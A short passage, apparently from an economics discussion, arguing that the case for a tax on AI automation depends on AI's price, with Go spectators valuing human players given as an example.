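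The case for such a tax also depends on the price of AI, because firms in the revised model automate too much only at intermediate prices. If AI were very cheap, a government that still wanted human illustrators would have to value them for something the model leaves out. Go fans, for example, pay to watch human players even though AI plays better.
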